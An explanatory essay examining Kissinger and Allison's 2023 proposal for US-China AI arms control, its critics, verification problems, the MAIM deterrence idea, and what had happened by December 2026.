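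AI is also digital, and how a country uses software is difficult to observe, whereas inspectors can count missiles. Kissinger and Allison themselves write that Cold War limits emerged "where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing", so this difficulty makes their proposal harder to carry out. Kissinger had already told an audience at MIT in 2019 that the transparency essential to arms control would be hard to establish for AI (The Tech, *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration*, 2019). Critics at NIPP have since argued that counting and capping do not suit a general-purpose technology.

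Kissinger and Allison overstate the difficulty of verifying limits on AI when they call its essence "conceptual". Their claim that only two countries can train the best models depends on "mass computing capacity", which means buildings full of chips. Satellite images can reveal such buildings, including the Huawei data center that Cottier and Bye studied. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large data centers, but they would find it much harder to verify a limit on what a government does with a finished model, because a copy fits on ordinary storage devices and leaves little to see from above.

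Nuclear arms control took decades, but Kissinger and Allison write that AI's speed "makes lengthy negotiations impossible". Yet much of what they recommend is slow. They want a national commission modeled on the one Schmidt chaired, which took more than two years to deliver its final report. An international framework and an agency would come later. If machines might be setting their own objectives by 2028, a commission that took as long as Schmidt's would use up about half the time available. Kissinger and Allison say the two presidents can start talking at once, without waiting for any of this.

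### What they recommend

Within the United States, the article calls for:

- a group inside each major AI company to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work;
- a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence, which would propose mandatory safeguards;
- among those safeguards, continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train models like GPT-4, and tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.

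Between the two countries, it calls for:

- a private, face-to-face conversation between Biden and Xi around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November;
- an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others, modeled on Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries that inform official diplomacy;
- later, formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI programs, leading to an international framework and the IAEA-like agency.

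Kissinger and Allison suggest that each president explain how he judges the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it keeps its companies from exporting risks to others. Their proposal leaves out the pledge not to fight a high-tech war, which Kissinger had wanted as "principle number one" a year earlier. The advisory group resembles the linked institutions he suggested then.

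"The Path to AI Arms Control" is surprisingly vague about what a treaty should contain. Kissinger and Allison name no weapon, capability or amount of computing power that either country should give up. The conversation they want between the two countries would still be a reasonable first step toward limits, since American and Soviet officials also had to learn how the other side thought about nuclear war.

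Allison became more specific a year later. At a Harvard event in November 2024, he and Schmidt called for an international ban on weapons that make their own decisions, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). They also wanted strict human control over AI systems that can improve themselves.

### "No one knows"

Allison returned to the argument on his own in 2024, after a week-long workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of former officials and business leaders. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he describes cross-examining the best-informed people there about the extreme risks, by which he meant AI that helps many more people make biological weapons and a general intelligence that could threaten human survival. He found that "no one knows" how likely these are or what to do about them.

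Allison takes some comfort from history, because the experts of the 1940s and 1950s were just as confused. The best idea of Stimson, one of the shrewdest statesmen of his time, was to share the bomb with Stalin. Ten years after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on governments to abolish war. Allison objects that this would have meant accepting whatever peaceful negotiation could achieve, even with Soviet troops in the middle of Europe. He prefers nuclear deterrence, which the statesmen of the day chose.

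Allison argues that the United States must remain the leader in AI and should also talk to China about limits. He says American security experts almost unanimously agree that the country must lead, but many of them consider talks "a fool's errand". He replies that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated even though each did everything it could to get ahead in nuclear weapons.

The reply is sound but leaves out that the country that is behind has less reason to accept a limit, because the limit may keep it behind. Ignatius reported in 2022 that, according to American officials, China would not discuss limiting its nuclear weapons until it had as many as the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union, too, agreed to cap its missile launchers only after it had roughly caught up. If China takes the same view of AI, the American lead that Allison wants to keep could stop China from accepting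 limits.

Allison is also much gloomier about Washington's power over American companies. He calls nationalizing the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy", because Americans distrust their government and politicians depend on wealthy donors. Without a major catastrophe, he expects the government to be no more successful at limiting AI than it was at limiting social media. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, because a president who cannot make American companies accept mandatory safeguards has little to offer Xi in return for Chinese ones.

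He ends with "good news": 78 years without a great-power war, 78 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war, and nine nuclear states, compared with the 25 to 30 that President Kennedy had expected by the 1970s. He finds this inspiring but thinks neither 78-year record is likely to last another generation.

### The three texts compared

| | Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Allison, 2024 |
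|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | Open questions; "skeptical" about machines escaping control | Serious enough that governments must act now | Frightening, but no one knows how likely |
| American lead | A race the US "can and must win" | A fact, with no strategy for keeping it | Must continue |
| China | On course to overtake the US | The only other AI superpower, behind in chips | The only other AI superpower |
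| Stimson's proposal | Perhaps a model for joint work on military AI | Led to a failed plan | Shows how confused wise people were |
| A plateau like MAD | None found | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Private companies | Ahead of the armed forces | Ahead of governments; need mandatory rules | Government unlikely to limit them |
| Talks with China | Worth exploring | A summit, an advisory group, later an agency | Worth pursuing, with no new steps |

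All three reflect the belief that rivals can share an interest in limits. Allison made the same point at a meeting in Dalian in June 2026, saying that the US and China recognize that some uses of AI may be bad for both, according to Cao (2026), in *‘Looming dangers’ under China-US ties*.

The biggest change was in urgency. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt only suspected that limiting "the unconstrained advance of AI" might be an area for cooperation. "The Path to AI Arms Control" repeats that phrase in 2023, but calls the danger so compelling that leaders "must act now". By 2024 Allison sounds less sure again. He also puts more weight on the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, calling them "more salient" than the similarities, where in 2023 they were "at least as significant".

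The 2023 article leaves out the 2020 essay's forecast that China would pull ahead and its long attack on China's use of AI to strengthen one-party rule, which would have been an awkward way to open a conversation with Xi. The 2024 essay omits the commission, the testing rules and the agency, but in it Allison recommends the 2023 article as "a good starting point", so he had probably not abandoned those proposals.

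A more serious omission is that Kissinger and Allison never ask whether AI will reach a plateau like MAD, which they credit with leading each superpower to limit itself. Allison had looked for such a plateau three years earlier and found none. They do point out that the superpowers found some shared interests before MAD, while each was still trying to win. That is a good argument for agreements on common hazards, such as agreements to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions or out of the hands of terrorists. It is a much weaker argument for limiting how capable models may become, because a country that expects to gain from the next model would have to give up that gain.

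## How was the proposal received, and how much of it has happened?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had discussed AI several times. They had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Neither country had accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. The national commission, mandatory federal testing and international agency that Kissinger and Allison wanted did not exist. There is no public evidence that their article caused any of the steps governments took.

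### A reply from Australia

Few analysts seem to have answered the article directly. One reply, *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), appeared in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Its writers share the worry about AI, especially as an aid to building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but doubt that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a nonproliferation system while "enforcing a regime of counter-proliferation that specifically targets China". The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

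They suggested starting instead with the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export rules on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons. It could extend those rules to AI models that help people make such weapons. China is not a member, so this would be easier to arrange but would leave out the country that matters most.

Restricting a rival's technology while seeking arms control with it is a real dilemma, but the Cold War suggests that governments can do both. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies jointly embargoed sensitive technology for the Soviet bloc, and they signed their main arms control treaties with Moscow during those years. Similarly, in November 2026 Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met and, by the American account, agreed on a principle for military AI. But China gave up little in that agreement,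 and nobody knows whether it would accept a more burdensome limit while under an embargo.

The debate about AI arms control is older than Kissinger and Allison's article and extends well beyond it. In the spring of 2023, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) examined what makes military AI hard to control in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Two contributions from July 2026 disagree with the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any deal, while MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favor technical exchange instead. Neither pair mentions the article, but their arguments bear on its premises.

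### "Never in history"

In 2024 Allison repeated a claim he credited to Kissinger, that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared in a rival's hands. The best counterexample is Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, which resulted from a policy review that Kissinger had ordered.

A defender of the rule can answer that Nixon had a substitute for biological weapons. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. They are also cheap, so American research risked showing poorer countries how to make a weapon of mass destruction. Nixon gave up little by renouncing them, and he made other countries less likely to develop them. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one," and no such substitute is obvious for AI.

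The case therefore gives little support to a general ban on advanced AI. It suggests that a great power may give up particular uses of a technology that help weak states and terrorists more than they help the great power, such as using AI to design dangerous viruses.

The secret Soviet biological weapons program that followed is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union hid much of the work behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

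### Counting chips

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call verification close to impossible. They argue that one model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein in one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* makes a related point about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Past arms control relied on outsiders being able to see tests, quantities or uses, which is unlikely to be possible with AI.

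The usual reply is that inspectors could count the hardware instead. Few companies can make the specialized chips, so inspectors could compare production records with the chips they found at declared sites and treat missing chips as a sign of a secret site.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on finding out where chips are, because they want export controls to cover "the chips already in the wild". They give good evidence that tracking is poor today. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. But an embargo has to track chips against the buyer's wishes, while a treaty could give inspectors the right to enter buildings and count them.

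Counting chips would still leave large gaps. Cottier and Bye's satellite-based estimate for a single Chinese site had a fourfold range, which is precise enough to detect a giant data center but not to enforce an exact ceiling. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

### Two powers and a thousand downloads

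Open-weight models are the main obstacle to the idea that two countries could contain the most dangerous AI, and neither the US nor China is trying to stop the spread of AI models in general. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chinese companies publish open-weight models to embed them in technology at home and abroad, and Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration also encourages open models, citing their "geostrategic value" in its 2025 AI plan.

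Closed models are easier to contain than open-weight ones, as events in 2026 showed. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but eventually shared it with 150 selected organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems. On June 12, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use until the government lifted the restriction on it. No government could restrict access to a released open-weight model this way, because people around the world would already have copies and could remove the safeguards.

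A company, rather than either government, made the first decision about Mythos. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that the leading laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules. An agreement between two presidents would therefore have to bind companies as well.

The premise holds only for as long as open models trail the best closed ones. If they trail by some months, Washington and Beijing could use that time to prepare defenses. That would be useful, but much less than nuclear nonproliferation has achieved.

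### Would limits help China?

Dodge and Hochberg think China favors AI arms control for two reasons. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record under nuclear treaties. They would instead deny China chips, software and talent as broadly as possible and have the United States advance as fast as it can.

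Whether a limit helps the country that is behind depends on the limit's terms. Dodge and Hochberg's argument works against a ceiling a little above the best American models, because that would slow the United States first and let China catch up. It doesn't work against a freeze at today's levels, which would keep China in second place and which Beijing might refuse for that reason.

The Soviet record on cheating is more mixed than they allow. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for years under a treaty without inspections. But in 1983 American satellites found a large radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, and after years of American complaints the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This record is a stronger reason to refuse promises that nobody can check than to refuse all promises.

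They also cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, which puts a time limit on their own strategy. An American government that expects its advantage to shrink might do better to use it to bargain while it lasts.

### Technical exchange instead

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, accept that the two countries should talk but think arms control is the wrong model. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models for cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and dangerous errors. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. They would keep export controls and China's open models off the agenda, and put off discussing "red lines" until the two sides trust each other more.

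This is closer to Kissinger and Allison's plan than it sounds. Their plan also begins with conversation and a group of scientists. Each country wanted the Cold War locks on nuclear weapons for its own safety, so the locks worked in the parallel way that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. The disagreement is about what should come next.

Recent nuclear history supports the modest view, because measures that each side wants anyway have outlasted the numerical limits. New START, which Kissinger and Allison had listed among the successes, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The locks and the hotline between Washington and Moscow are still in use.

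But exchange also has a limit. Although better testing helps a government that wants to be careful, it does little for one that would like to slow down but fears its rival will not, and that fear is the problem arms control is supposed to solve.

### Schmidt's answer to the question about MAD

In 2020 Allison and Schmidt looked for a point at which the AI race might level off, as the nuclear race did under mutual assured destruction (MAD), and found none. Schmidt proposed such a point in March 2025, together with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

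A state that races to build AI far beyond everyone else's puts every country in danger if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate the others if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think those rivals also have the means. They could secretly spoil a training run, attack the data center's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. A government that expects this will not start the race. The three think the world is already close to this kind of deterrence.

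MAIM differs from a plateau because a better model would still bring an advantage, and the ceiling would exist only because rivals enforced it. But if the threat of sabotage were believable, a state would give up little by promising to stop at the point where it expected sabotage. "The Path to AI Arms Control" lacks anything that would make such a promise so small a sacrifice.

The main objection to MAIM is that a country has to act before its rival's system is finished and guess how close that is, whereas under MAD it retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Waiting too long could be fatal, so a nervous government would be tempted to strike early, and its rival would be tempted to hide the project and hurry. The ABM Treaty was meant to reduce this kind of pressure to strike first. Inspections would improve the guesses, so MAIM needs verification almost as much as a treaty does.

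### The recommendations, three years on

| Proposed in October 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi discuss AI | They met in November 2023 and agreed to official talks |
| A joint advisory group of scientists | Unofficial dialogues, some older than the article; no known group created by the presidents |
| Groups in AI companies to study wider effects | Several companies have them, some from before the article |
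| A national commission of former leaders | Not created |
| Continuous assessment of computing power | Biden required reports on the largest training runs; Trump revoked the order |
| Mandatory tests for extreme risks | No federal law |
| Formal negotiations and an agency like the IAEA | A dialogue between two countries; no agency |

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023, about a month after the article appeared. Officials were planning the meeting before the article came out, so it is very unlikely that the article led to it. The official talks that followed in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

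In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This comes closest to what Kissinger and Allison wanted, which was limits on AI before it became part of each country's security system. The statement doesn't provide for inspections. Each side already had its own reasons to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two negotiated only when and how to announce the statement.

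US–China talks on AI resumed under Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement in April 2026 the turning point, which is a more plausible cause than the 2023 article. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue, and the first session was held in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls the technology AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover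 or what each government would have to tell the other. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next session, in Shenzhen in November, to cover testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate session took place, but Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,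 Bessent says* (2026).

The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account, and his wording varied. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" by AI, and at another only "major" military operations. The narrower version would leave each army free to automate a great deal, including the choice of individual targets. So far the two governments have agreed on principles for using AI, which are very hard to verify, but have not limited the size of their data centers, which inspectors could at least partly measure.

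### Rules at home and the missing agency

The domestic half of the plan has fared worse. Two weeks after the article appeared, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. The order came close to two of the recommended safeguards, but his officials had been working on it for months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration has since set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on risks. MacCarthy and Schonander welcome the framework, but it falls well short of the mandatory rules Kissinger and Allison wanted.

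Companies have shown some restraint without a law requiring it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing AI development, according to ABC News. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which suggests that a slowdown by one country's companies could be fragile.

An international agency looks even further off. Like Kissinger and Allison, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Existing efforts are split between a network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 without China, and China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg regard the Chinese plan as a way for Beijing to write the rules. They also warn that the IAEA's early history weakens the case for an AI equivalent,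 because some of the knowledge and equipment shared for peaceful purposes ended up in weapons programs.

Trump has ruled out anything of the kind for now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that he promised in Shenzhen to block "globalist regulation" of AI, on the same trip that produced the understanding about its military use.
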